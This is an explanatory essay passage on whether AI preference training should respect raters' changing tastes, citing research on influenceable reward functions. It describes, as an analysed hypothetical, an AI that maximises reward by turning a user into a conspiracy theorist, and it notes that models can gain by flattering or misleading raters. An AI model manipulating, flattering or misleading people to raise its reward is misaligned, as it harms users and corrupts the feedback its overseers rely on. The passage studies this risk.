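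The argument against is that the standard stops testing anything. A company that changes what people like and then measures success by what they like can succeed without improving its product. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example in which an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates them at first, so showing him the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. The AI breaks even after two steps and is ahead from the third. If it adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, its best plan over more than two steps is to convert him.

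Most people would side with the original Bob. Yet the same numbers describe someone who hates piano practice at first and later loves it, and there most people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics can't settle which preferences should count. They compare eight possible standards and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. Four of them have a fairly direct counterpart for a chatbot's prose:

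| Whose taste counts | What the company would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People's taste at the start | Keep using ratings from 2022 | Locks in old preferences, including bad ones |
| People's taste at each moment | Use each year's new ratings | Rewards a model for changing taste to suit itself |
| The taste people would have had without AI | Estimate it, perhaps from people who avoid chatbots | Rules out changes for the better, and is hard to measure |
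| Every taste people could have | Make only changes that all of them accept | May allow almost no changes |

Carroll and colleagues warn that regularly retraining the reward model, which looks like a compromise, may not undo a change that has already happened. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, for example, he will ask for more conspiracy theories every time someone consults him.

Deliberate manipulation of taste is less likely with chatbot prose than in Bob's case, where the AI plans several steps ahead and gains by changing him. Ordinary preference training rewards a model for a single answer or conversation, so it creates no incentive to shape a rater's taste over several years. The model can still gain by flattering or misleading the rater within that conversation. Any long-term drift in taste would be an unintended side effect, but it would still shift the ratings.

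Whether a change in raters' taste makes their ratings wrong also depends on what the company asked them to judge. If it asked which answer is more accurate, a change in taste doesn't justify a different rating, because liking headings doesn't make a claim true. If it asked which answer they would rather read, there is a strong case for accepting their current taste. Many comparisons combine the two questions under "helpfulness", so a change in taste can be mistaken for a change in quality.

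People's later judgements provide a test that favours neither the judgements of 2022 nor those of the present. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that an immediate rating may not match what someone thinks after acting on an answer and seeing how things turned out. A tenant might prefer the longer answer about a deposit on first reading, then miss the deadline and wish a month later that the answer had mentioned it in the first line. AI may have influenced the later judgement too, but a chatbot's style can't change the fact that the tenant missed the deadline.

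For matters of style alone, there may be no such fact. A company could let people use a plain version and an AI-like version for a month each, tell them that years of reading chatbots may have shaped their preference, and ask which they want to keep. If most of them knowingly chose the AI-like version, it would be hard to say what the reward model had got wrong.
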